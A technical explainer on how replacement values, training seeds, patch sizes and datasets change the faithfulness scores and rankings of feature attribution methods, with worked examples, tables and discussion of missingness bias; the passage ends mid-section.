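# How Training Seeds, Datasets and Evaluation Settings Change the Faithfulness Scores of Attribution Methods

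## What is a faithfulness score, and what choices go into it?

An attribution method takes a trained machine-learning model and one input, and gives each feature of that input a number for its importance to the model's output. Features can be pixels, words or the columns of a table. For an image, researchers usually draw the numbers as a coloured overlay called a heatmap. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) includes a photograph of several sheep in which the image classifier ResNet50 found a cow. In the heatmap for the "cow" output, the high numbers lay on the black sheep. If a sentiment classifier labels the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive, an attribution method might give "superb" 0.7, "thin" −0.4 and the other words numbers near zero.

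Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often disagree about the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation. A faithfulness score is meant to help choose between methods. Evaluators usually compute it by removing the features with the highest attributions and measuring how the model's output changes. But the scores also change when an evaluator picks a different colour to replace removed pixels, switches to another dataset or retrains the model from another random seed, and sometimes a different method then scores best.

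### Faithfulness without an answer key

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) adopts a definition of faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. The classifier may well have relied on the road, in which case a heatmap that correctly highlights the road will score worse when evaluated against a hand-drawn box around the car.

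Human judges cannot determine whether an explanation is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg put it, people who understood the model well enough to grade an explanation would not need one. Annotators' labels record what the model should have used, not necessarily what it did use. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with the prediction.

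Sarpong and Commey describe one way around the problem. Researchers inject a known shortcut word into the training text, confirm that the trained model uses it, and check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. This gives ground truth, but only for the planted word. For an ordinary model, the evaluator has to rely on experiments. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) point out in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that, with no true attributions to calibrate against, nobody can establish which way of running the experiment is correct.

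### The deletion test

The deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues is the standard experiment for images. Let $x$ be an image and $s(x)$ the probability that the model gives to the class it predicts for $x$. The evaluator cuts the image into $K$ patches of equal size, adds up the attributions inside each patch, and ranks the patches from the highest total to the lowest. Next comes the removal: the evaluator overwrites the top patch with some replacement value, such as black, and reads the probability of the same class again. Then the second patch goes as well, with another reading, and so on until nothing of the image is left. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its top $k$ patches, and $x^{(0)}$ the untouched image, the score is the area under the curve of readings, which for evenly spaced readings is roughly their average:

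$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K} s\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

A lower score is better. Suppose that with four patches, the readings are 0.90, 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02 under method A, and 0.90, 0.80, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.02 under method B. Both curves start and end at the same values, but A ranks the decisive patch first, so A's score, the mean of its readings, is 0.30, compared with 0.47 for B.

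By this point the evaluator has already made several choices, including how to normalise the scores. Methods produce numbers on very different scales, some with signs and some without, and the choice of normalisation can affect the ranking. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation keeps patches of equal size in the same order. Taking absolute values can change the order. In the sentence about the film, it would move "thin" from last place to second.

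Patch size, the number of neighbouring pixels treated as one unit, is a compromise. Wickstrøm and colleagues note that small units require many runs of the model and can cause adversarial effects, in which a tiny change to a few pixels swings the output. Large units give a curve too coarse to separate two methods. The evaluator also chooses the step size, which is how many patches to remove between readings, and when to stop. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies continue to the last pixel, but others stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels.

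The replacement value is harder to settle. Black does little to an image whose background is already black. Petsiuk and colleagues rejected blur for deletion because a good classifier can reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings, so they used a constant value. Any replacement also tends to produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the inputs on which the model was trained, and a falling probability may then reflect the strangeness of the picture more than the loss of evidence. (ROAR, which removes the features from the whole dataset and trains a new model, is a response to this worry.)

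The order above, most relevant first (MoRF), can be reversed to remove the least relevant features first (LeRF). Under LeRF, a good attribution keeps the probability high for as long as possible, so a larger area is better.

Last comes the summary statistic. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, had already run a test of this kind and reported the area over the curve, or AOPC, which averages the drops instead of the readings:

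$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big(s\big(x^{(0)}\big) - s\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big)\right\rangle$$

Here $L$ is the number of removal steps and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. For a single image, this is $s(x)$ minus the deletion score, so methods A and B above get 0.60 and 0.43. The two statistics therefore rank methods in the same order when every other setting is equal. Samek and colleagues also removed patches in a random order. This gives a minimum score that a method should beat, since the class score drops quickly for some images whichever patches are removed first.

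### Insertion, correlation and the scores for text

Insertion reverses the deletion test. The evaluator starts from an image with every patch replaced, restores the most important patches first, and averages the classifier's outputs along the way. Here, a higher average is better. If the replacement values match those of a deletion test, insertion produces the same images as deleting the least relevant patches first, but in reverse order, so the two tests give the same score. In practice, the replacement values differ. Petsiuk and colleagues found that restoring patches onto a plain background can create false evidence; for example, the classifier may label an oval patch a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image, which also raised the scores of all the methods they compared.

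*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion over insertion because deletion starts close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it, at an arbitrary picture. The paper also reports that sharp heatmaps tend to do well on deletion and spread-out ones on insertion. So when a method wins one test and loses the other, the difference may only reflect how sharp or spread out its heatmaps are.

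Other scores dispense with the curve. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines faithfulness as a correlation. The evaluator draws many random subsets $S$ of the features, all of one size, replaces each subset in turn, and correlates the sum of its attributions with the resulting drop in output:

$$\underset{S}{\text{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S})\Big)$$

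where $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $x^{\setminus S}$ the input with $S$ replaced. Even 100 features have about 17 trillion subsets of size ten, so evaluators can only sample, and the score is itself a random estimate. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, list several relatives. One version replaces a single feature at a time. Sensitivity-n is stricter and requires the attributions in every subset of size $n$ to add up to the drop exactly. Infidelity measures the average squared error of the attribution as a forecast of the change:

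$$\text{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

with $I$ a random perturbation of the input. Normalisation matters far more here than in a deletion test. Doubling every attribution leaves deletion and correlation untouched, yet it can ruin infidelity, which depends on the actual size of the numbers.

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed a pair of scores for a rationale $R$, a set of words that supposedly explains the prediction:

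$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x\setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x)-s(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability after the evaluator deletes the rationale, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the drop when the model is given only the rationale, and it should be low. An attribution gives every word a number, so the evaluator must first decide how many of the top-ranked words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues either set this to the average length of human rationales in each dataset or averaged the score over several cut-offs.

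An evaluation setting is one full combination of all these choices. The published settings have little in common:

| Test | Unit | Replacement value | Share removed or restored | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and colleagues, region perturbation | 9×9 pixels | Uniform random values | First 100 patches, 15.7% of the image | Average drop |
| Petsiuk and colleagues, deletion | Pixels | Constant value | Whole image | Area under the curve |
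| Petsiuk and colleagues, insertion | Pixels | Blur, as the starting canvas | Whole image | Area under the curve |
| DeYoung and colleagues, comprehensiveness | Word pieces | None, the text gets shorter | Top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% | Average drop |

### Ranking reversal and rank correlation

Most readers of an evaluation want to know which method came first, so the order matters more than the raw scores. A ranking reversal occurs when changing the setting, dataset or seed makes the method that looked worse look better. Using a different faithfulness score can also reverse the ranking. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are pairwise "rank-non-equivalent", meaning that for any two of these scores, there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the two scores rank in opposite order.

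In 2019, DeYoung and colleagues compared three attribution methods and a random control on a classifier that answers multiple-choice questions about common sense. The first method, LIME, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on many perturbed copies of the input. The second uses the gradient, or slope, of the output with respect to each word, and the third uses the classifier's own attention weights.

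| Method | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Rank | Sufficiency (low is good) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.223 | 1 | 0.143 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.124 | 2 | 0.226 | 4 |
| Attention | 0.080 | 3 | 0.217 | 2 |
| Random control | 0.072 | 4 | 0.224 | 3 |

LIME wins both times, but the gradient falls from second place to last, behind words chosen at random. A rank correlation condenses such a comparison into one number between −1 and 1. Spearman's rho uses the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each of the $n$ methods:

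$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The differences here are 0, 2, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 6, so rho is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. To calculate Kendall's tau, we count how many pairs of methods keep their order and how many reverse it. Four of the six pairs keep their order and two reverse it, so tau is (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33.

Neither number shows where in the ranking the reversal happened. On film reviews, the same three methods and control give a rho of 0.8 between the two scores, because attention and the gradient swap the middle places. Rho would also be 0.8 if the top two had swapped, even though a different method would then rank first. With only four methods, a high rho can also easily arise by chance. Of the 24 possible orders, four reach at least 0.8 against any given ranking, so a random order would do so one time in six. A reversal can also depend on a very small difference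 in scores. In the table, the gradient falls below the random control by only 0.002 (0.226 against 0.224).

### Three kinds of variation

Whether such a gap is meaningful depends on its source. Some variation comes from deliberate choices of evaluation setting, dataset and model. A second run with the same choices reproduces their effect, so averaging over more images does not remove it.

The training seed is the number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Training with a different seed produces a different network, often with nearly the same accuracy. If the new network relies on different features, a faithful attribution should change too.

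Scores also depend on randomness in the evaluation itself, through which images are drawn and which random masks or fill values the software produces. Samek and colleagues filled removed patches with random values, so they repeated the process ten times and averaged over 5,040 images per dataset. Repetition reduces this kind of variation, and a confidence interval can show how much is left, but not how a different replacement value or training seed would have changed the score.

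An attribution can also be unstable before anyone scores it. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, studied seven attribution methods on 1,735 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, and a version of each trained to resist small adversarial changes to the pixels. They varied the settings of the attribution methods and kept the classifiers fixed. The seed and patch size in their study are therefore settings of the attribution method, distinct from the training seed and the evaluator's patch size.

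The heatmaps changed a good deal. LIME masks random regions of the image, and its heatmap for the same prediction changed with the random seed. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gave smoother maps as the number of copies grew. Another method slides a square patch across the image and records the drop in probability, and its heatmaps depended heavily on the size of the patch. When Bansal and colleagues tried it on a tennis ball against a black background, patches much smaller than the ball produced a blank heatmap, and patches much larger than the ball highlighted an area bigger than the ball.

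They then scored the heatmaps by deletion, insertion and localisation. Localisation measures how well a heatmap agrees with the object's outline, so it is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. For an individual image, all three scores varied with the explainer's settings. Localisation varied by far the most, with a standard deviation of about half its mean for the ordinary classifiers. The dataset averages that papers normally report did not reflect this sensitivity.

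Averaging explains much of the discrepancy. If a new LIME seed raises the scores of some images and lowers those of others, independently, the effects cancel, and averaging over 1,735 images shrinks the spread by a factor of about 42. The effects don't cancel when a setting shifts most images' scores in the same direction. For example, changing the number of regions into which LIME divides the image moved the average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed, measured by standard deviation. When only the seed changes, the average can therefore stay steady even if the heatmap looks different each time a doctor reruns LIME on the same scan. A deletion score can also change while the heatmap stays the same, as happens when the evaluator fills deleted regions with blur instead of black.

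## How does the value put in place of removed features change the ranking?

A model with two features is enough to reverse a deletion ranking. Take

$$f(x_1,x_2)=1\cdot x_1+2\cdot x_2$$

at the input $x=(0.9,\ 0.6)$, and think of the features as two pixels whose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The output is 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.1. An evaluator can remove the pixels in only two orders. The table gives the model's output before removal, after one pixel and after both, and the area under the straight lines that join these readings. (Averaging the three readings leads to the same winners.)

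| Replacement value | Removed first | Readings | Area (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | $x_2$ | 2.1, 0.9, 0 | **1.95** |
| Black (0) | $x_1$ | 2.1, 1.2, 0 | 2.25 |
| Grey (0.5) | $x_2$ | 2.1, 1.9, 1.5 | 3.70 |
| Grey (0.5) | $x_1$ | 2.1, 1.7, 1.5 | **3.50** |

For the same model and input, an attribution method does better by ranking $x_2$ first if removed pixels are painted black, but by ranking $x_1$ first if they are painted grey. The second pixel has the larger weight, but its brightness of 0.6 is close to grey, so painting it grey lowers the output by only 0.2, compared with 0.4 for the first pixel.

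Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, depends on a similar choice. It moves in a straight line from a starting image $x'$ to the real image $x$, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each pixel has travelled:

$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In a linear model the gradient is the weight $w_i$, so the attribution is $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$. With a black baseline, the two pixels get 0.9 and 1.2, so $x_2$ ranks first. With a grey baseline, they get 0.4 and 0.2, so $x_1$ ranks first. Each version of Integrated Gradients therefore scores higher than the other when the deletion test replaces pixels with its own baseline colour. Both attributions are correct, but the first divides up the difference of 2.1 between the model's outputs for this image and a black one, while the second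 divides up the difference of 0.6 between its outputs for this image and a grey one. Deleting pixels to black favours the first attribution, but the test provides no reason to prefer a comparison with black.

Papers often use "baseline" for both a method's starting image and a test's replacement value, which makes the overlap between them easy to miss.

In any linear model, replacing feature $i$ with the value $b$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i-b)$, regardless of which other features have already been removed, so the best deletion order starts with the largest drop. In the example, the drops are $0.9-b$ for the first pixel and $1.2-2b$ for the second, which are equal at $b=0.3$. With a darker replacement it is better to remove $x_2$ first, and with a lighter one it is better to remove $x_1$ first. The plain gradient ranks the pixels by their weights of 1 and 2, so it always puts $x_2$ first,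 which is the best order only when $b$ is at most 0.3.

### Two propositions about linear models

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) looks for the best method on linear models with any number of features. On these models, many attribution methods reduce to a short formula. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both return the weights $w_i$. Gradient×Input, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, returns $w_i x_i$. Occlusion, which blacks out one feature at a time and records the drop in the model's output, also returns $w_i x_i$, as does Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. RISE, which averages the model's output over random masks that leave feature $i$ visible, returns half of $w_i x_i$ plus a constant, so it ranks the features in the same order.

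Their first proposition concerns removal with zeros. Let $u_i$ be the feature that the evaluator removes in step $i$, out of $d$ features. The sum of the readings after each removal is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)=d\,f(x)-\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}x_{u_i}$$

The first feature removed lowers all $d$ readings, the second lowers $d-1$, and the last lowers only one. Removing the features with the largest $w_i x_i$ first therefore minimizes the sum. Gradient×Input, occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients from black all produce that order, so all four are optimal. The printed proof omits the minus sign before the second sum, which would imply the opposite order, but the proposition is correct.

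The second proposition is not. Here the evaluator adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, and Picard and colleagues conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal. But this noise is 0.5 on average, so removing feature $i$ changes the expected output by $+w_i/2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(k)}\big)=d\,f(x)+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}$$

This sum is smallest when the smallest weights come first. Ranking by the gradient puts the largest weights first, which is the worst possible order. In the two-pixel example, the gradient's order gives expected readings of 2.1, 3.1 and 3.6 and an area of 5.95, while the reverse order gives 2.1, 2.6 and 3.6 and an area of 5.45. The proposition would hold for noise with a negative average. With noise that averages zero, every order would have the same expected score.

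Adding noise also differs from Picard and colleagues' experiments, which overwrite pixels with noise. In a linear model, overwriting with uniform noise has the same expected effect as overwriting with mid-grey, so the best order ranks features by $w_i(x_i-0.5)$. Their wider claim still holds despite the mistake, because black and grey replacements already have different optimal methods.

They add the corollary that the best order for deletion is also the best order for insertion, because restoring a feature raises a linear model's output by exactly the amount that removing it would take away. In theory, insertion rankings should therefore depend on the replacement value just as much as deletion rankings do.

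### How far rankings move on real networks

For a deep network, nobody can read the best order off the weights, so Picard and colleagues measured the effect instead. They ran the deletion test on a ResNet50 with more than 15 attribution methods and more than 2,000 photographs from ImageNet. They repeated the test with a range of replacement values, 11 in all:

- zero, a random colour, and the mean and median colour of the dataset;
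- the mean colour of the image itself;
- uniform noise and Gaussian noise;
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area;
- two versions that scramble the image's spatial frequencies, one their magnitudes and the other their phases.

Deletion rankings changed so much with the replacement value that Picard and colleagues consider the deletion score unreliable for comparing methods. Insertion rankings were much more stable. On a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into patches and processes them as separate tokens, deletion was as unreliable as on the ResNet50, and insertion also became somewhat unstable.

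Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, measured how much the ranking changes. They used a ResNet-50 and computed twelve heatmaps for each of 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Nine came from attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, RISE and several methods that combine the activation maps inside the network. The other three were dummies that contain no information about the model: random numbers, the output of an edge filter, and a fixed blob in the middle of the picture. They ranked the twelve with six faithfulness scores, using four replacement values: black, white, random values between 0 and 1, and random values between the minimum and maximum of the image or patch.

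For each score, Kendall's tau compares the rankings under different replacement values:

| Score | What it does | Kendall's tau between replacement values |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | Deletes square patches | Above 0.85 throughout |
| Pixel Flipping | Deletes pixels | Below 0.9 throughout, in places below 0.2 |
| Monotonicity (Arya) | Restores features from least to most important and counts how often the output rises | Below 0.9 throughout, in places below 0.2 |
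| Monotonicity (Nguyen) | A similar test based on the uncertainty of the output | Below 0.9 throughout |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Correlates summed attributions with the drop, for subsets of features | Below 0.9 throughout |
| Faithfulness Estimate | Correlates attributions with the drop | Below 0.9 throughout |

Twelve heatmaps form 66 pairs, so a tau of 0.85 means that about five pairs swap order when the replacement value changes. At a tau below 0.2, at least 27 pairs swap, while two unrelated rankings would differ on about 33. For Pixel Flipping, another name for the deletion test, some changes of replacement colour therefore reordered the heatmaps almost as much as a random shuffle would.

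Agreement between two scores also depended on the replacement value. Pixel Flipping and Arya's monotonicity had a tau of −0.67 when white replaced the removed features and −0.01 when the image's own range of values was used. Depending on the fill, an evaluator would report either that the two scores contradict each other (white) or that they are unrelated (the image's range).

On the ResNet-50, both Selectivity and Pixel Flipping gave the random heatmap a good rank, which is a reason to doubt Selectivity even though it looks like the safe choice in this table. None of the six scores consistently put all three dummy heatmaps at the bottom. A ranking can therefore stay stable when the replacement value changes and still place a meaningless heatmap above real ones.

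The replacement value can affect whether a paper can claim that its new method beats an existing one. *MambaLIFT* (2026) introduces an attribution method for the image classifier VMamba and compares it mainly with an existing method, MambaLRP. The score is the area under the curve when the least relevant pixels are removed first, minus the area when the most relevant are removed first, so higher is better. On 1,000 photographs with the mean colour as the replacement, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 against MambaLRP's 3.88 on the small version of VMamba, and 3.81 against 3.72 on the larger one. Both differences were statistically significant. With the same heatmaps but blur as the replacement, the result on the small version supported only the claim that MambaLIFT was not worse than MambaLRP by more than 0.10. On the larger version, the two methods were equivalent within that margin.

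Only a small part of the change arises because blur removes less than a flat colour does and so compresses all the differences. On the small network, the lead over MambaLRP shrank by about four-fifths, while the lead over Integrated Gradients shrank by less than a quarter. The researchers had also tuned both methods on a separate set of photographs with mean colour as the replacement, so the blur test used a replacement for which neither method had been tuned.

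### Does sharing a value with the test help?

In a linear model, Integrated Gradients scores highest when its starting image matches the replacement value, but *MambaLIFT* shows that this does not always hold in deep networks. With mean colour as the replacement, Integrated Gradients scored 0.42 on the small network when it started from the mean colour and 2.54 when it was averaged over four noise starting images. A random order scored 0.01. On the larger network, the two Integrated Gradients scores were 0.49 and 2.68.

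The difference probably comes from interactions between pixels. Integrated Gradients fades in all the pixels together along a straight line, whereas the deletion test removes them group by group. In a linear model, both assign the same drop to each pixel. In a deep network, the effect of losing one pixel depends on which others remain, so the average gradient along the straight line may predict the effect of deletion poorly. Averaging over four starting images may also smooth out some erratic gradients. An evaluator therefore can't fix the comparison just by matching the two values, or assume that a matched method had an unfair advantage.

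Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) varied only the starting image in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. Their method, ERIG, also follows a path from a starting image to the real one. At each step it divides the change in output among the pixels according to their squared gradients, with a control that keeps a few pixels with extreme gradients from receiving all of it. They tested twelve starting images on the vision transformer EVA-02 and the convolutional network ResNet101. Overlap in the table is a localisation score, not a faithfulness score.

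| Starting image | Insertion, EVA-02 | Insertion, ResNet101 | Overlap, EVA-02 | Overlap, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.591 | 0.489 | 0.132 | 0.162 |
| All ones | 0.587 | 0.492 | 0.121 | 0.157 |
| Mean colour | 0.591 | 0.490 | 0.123 | 0.156 |
| Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.455 | 0.091 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.457 | 0.032 | 0.158 |

Replacing removed features with different constant colours gives closely matching results on both networks. Uniform noise raised the insertion score by 4.5% on EVA-02 but lowered it by 7% on ResNet101, and it lowered overlap on EVA-02 but raised it on ResNet101. The effect of noise on one network therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

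Myana and colleagues argue that their comparison with other methods still holds because every method started from the same black image, but they tried other starting images only with ERIG. On ResNet101, ERIG's insertion score ranged from 0.425 to 0.492 across the twelve starting images, while its closest competitor scored 0.003 higher than ERIG with the black image. These results don't show which of the two would score higher with a different starting image.

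The close agreement among constant colours may not carry over to other methods. In the MambaLIFT experiments, changing the starting image from mean colour to black produced heatmaps whose rank correlation with the originals was only 0.11. MambaLIFT and Integrated Gradients multiply by the difference between the pixel and the starting image, so a pixel that already has the starting colour gets an attribution of zero. ERIG's formula has no such factor, which is a likely reason its results vary little between constant colours.

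### A blacked-out region is not an empty one

All these tests assume that the replacement value removes information without adding any. A person usually understands that a black square on a photograph covers something, but a convolutional network such as ResNet requires a value at every pixel and applies its filters to the whole image, so it processes the square and its sharp edges as part of the scene. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the resulting distortion missingness bias.

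In one of their examples, a ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of a flatworm until they blacked out some of the patches. Depending on which patches they removed, it then predicted a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. The scattered black squares do make the picture resemble a crossword. To find out how general this was, they removed 16×16-pixel patches from ImageNet photographs and counted the predictions. As more patches turned black, the ResNet's predictions became concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. By the time they had removed a quarter of the image, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original object.

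Using a vision transformer can avoid this problem. It processes patches as separate tokens, each labelled with its position, so the evaluator can leave out the tokens of the removed patches and put nothing in their place. When Jain and colleagues did this with a transformer of similar size, the predictions stayed spread over the classes and were usually still the original object or something related. The benefit comes from dropping the tokens, since Picard and colleagues replaced pixels in their vision transformer instead, and its deletion rankings were as unstable as those of the ResNet50.

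Jain and colleagues then tested how the bias affects an evaluation. They computed LIME explanations, removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many images kept their original class. For each network they compared four rankings: its own explanation, one from a second copy of the network trained with a different seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet-50, all four changed the predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer with dropped tokens, its own explanation changed the most predictions, followed by the second copy's, while the ResNet's explanation and the random ranking had little effect.

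The bias could explain the ResNet result in two ways. It may have made the test less sensitive, or it may have already distorted the explanations, because LIME also masks parts of the image. There is also evidence for the second possibility. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, the top features for the ResNet agreed across colours hardly more than random choices would. In either case, the test could not distinguish an explanation from a random ranking on this network. The four rankings became distinguishable after they retrained the ResNet on images with half the patches blacked out, but the test was then measuring a new network.

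These results support the out-of-distribution objection to removal tests. Attribution methods remove pixels in different patterns. One heatmap may lead to a compact hole and another to thousands of isolated dots, so the strangeness of the altered pictures can affect the methods' scores unequally and change their ranking. Stassin and colleagues observe that gradient-based methods, whose heatmaps consist of fine scattered pixels, beat the others most of the time. They advise using Pixel Flipping and Selectivity only to compare methods with similar heatmaps.

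The distortion matters most when one class looks like an input with features removed. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a brain scan classifier that correctly found a tumour. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, its answer changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. In a deletion test, those irrelevant parts would appear important to the diagnosis.

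### Why insertion rankings look stable

Insertion starts from an image in which the evaluator has replaced everything, so its score should depend more on out-of-distribution images than deletion's does. Picard and colleagues measured how far out of distribution each image along the way was by taking the distance from the network's internal activations on that image to its nearest activations on a training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far out of distribution, whereas 80% of the deletion score came from early steps, when the image was still close to a normal photograph.

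They attribute the stable rankings to the starting image of each insertion run, which is unlike anything in the training data whatever the fill. The methods that produce an image resembling the training data in the fewest steps score highest, and they tend to be the same methods for every fill. If this is right, the stable ranking reflects how the network responds to strange images more than which features it used for the original prediction.

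The measurement shows where the insertion score comes from, but the link to stability remains a conjecture. Picard and colleagues did not, for example, compare insertion rankings with and without the most unusual images. The conjecture does fit the linear theory, which gives no reason to expect insertion to be more stable than deletion. It also fits Sridhar and colleagues' observation that missingness bias worsens as the share of removed features grows.

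Combining the insertion and deletion tests does not reliably stop the ranking from changing with the replacement value. Earlier researchers proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score and found that rankings became more consistent across replacement values. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacement values and found the combined score as unstable as the separate scores. They suspect that the earlier study included too few replacement values that remove much information. The VMamba experiments used the same kind of combined score, and their comparison with MambaLRP also changed with the replacement value.

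### The search for a neutral value

A good replacement value should remove the information in a region while keeping the picture in distribution. Picard and colleagues measured removal by the drop in the network's raw outputs, called logits, and compared it with the picture's distance from the training images. None of the usual values did well on both measures. The more information a value removed, the further it pushed the picture out of distribution. They also gave a ResNet50 images made only of the replacement, and for most values the network still confidently predicted a class.

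A generative model can fill the removed region so that the result still looks like a photograph, but this can give a faithful heatmap a bad score. (ROAD, a test described in the next section, uses a much simpler fill based on neighbouring pixels.) Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful heatmap highlights the snow and the evaluator removes it, but the generative model paints it back in based on the rest of the picture. The probability of "husky" stays high, so the heatmap scores badly. Picard and colleagues also show two quite different removal masks, one random and one structured, that lead to nearly the same repainted picture and would therefore get the same deletion score.

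From this they conclude that the replacement should not depend on the image. It should depend on the model, since each network has its own version of an empty picture. They therefore search for an image that drives the activations $f_\ell$ in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that only the constant terms of the last layer are left to determine the output:

$$\varphi^{*}=\arg\min_{\varphi}\big\|f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\|_2^2$$

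Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts a spatial-frequency description back into pixels. The magnitudes $r$ stay at the dataset's average, which keeps the texture fairly natural, and the search adjusts only the phases $\varphi$. The resulting images look very different for different networks. When used as replacements, they removed more information than the fixed values did and stayed closer to the training images.

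This solution has several limits. The search can get stuck before it finds the emptiest image. Each network needs its own replacement, which makes scores harder to compare between networks. An image that is neutral as a whole may stop being neutral when the evaluator pastes a piece of it into a photograph, where it has edges and surroundings. A better compromise between the two goals also does not show that the resulting ranking of methods is more accurate, because there were no known correct attributions to compare it with.

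A neutral fill is even harder to choose for medical images, because an empty-looking region may itself be a diagnostic sign. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compares three fills for removed pixels: the mean of the image, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the average value at that position across all healthy training scans. The healthy average is a sensible way to represent the absence of disease. The results still varied with the fill, and the researchers say it is unclear which values are truly neutral.

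Sridhar and colleagues keep the replacement value and correct the network's outputs. They collect the network's logits $z$ on images with parts removed, and fit a linear correction $Wz+b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the network's prediction on the complete image. They measure bias as the shift in how often each class is predicted. On medical images, text and tables, the correction often reduced this shift more than retraining or changing the architecture did, while filling in average values gave inconsistent results. On two of the tabular datasets, a model with built-in support for missing values became more biased when they used it, so built-in support does not guarantee unbiased predictions.

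The correction has a drawback in deletion tests because it is trained to recover the original answer from a damaged input, while the test depends on the answer getting worse when real evidence is removed. A linear correction cannot restore removed evidence, but it can push the output towards classes that were common in its training examples. The resulting explanations also describe the corrected model, which may differ from the one in use.

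Because no replacement value is neutral, some researchers average over several. *Learn to Rank* (2026) compares attribution methods on ImageNet and averages every score over black, mean colour and blur. Averaging makes it harder for a method to win just because it happens to suit one value, but the result still depends on which values are included, and the value that produces the largest gaps between methods has the most influence. In the two-pixel model, averaging the areas for black and grey gives 2.825 for removing $x_2$ first and 2.875 for removing $x_1$ first. Removing $x_2$ first wins only because it leads by 0.30 with black and trails by 0.20 with grey, and the average doesn't show this reversal.

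## How do patch size, step size and removal order change the score?

An evaluator who has chosen a replacement value still has to decide how much of the image to remove between two readings. Suppose a deletion test gives these probabilities for two attribution methods:

| Share removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Method B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0 |

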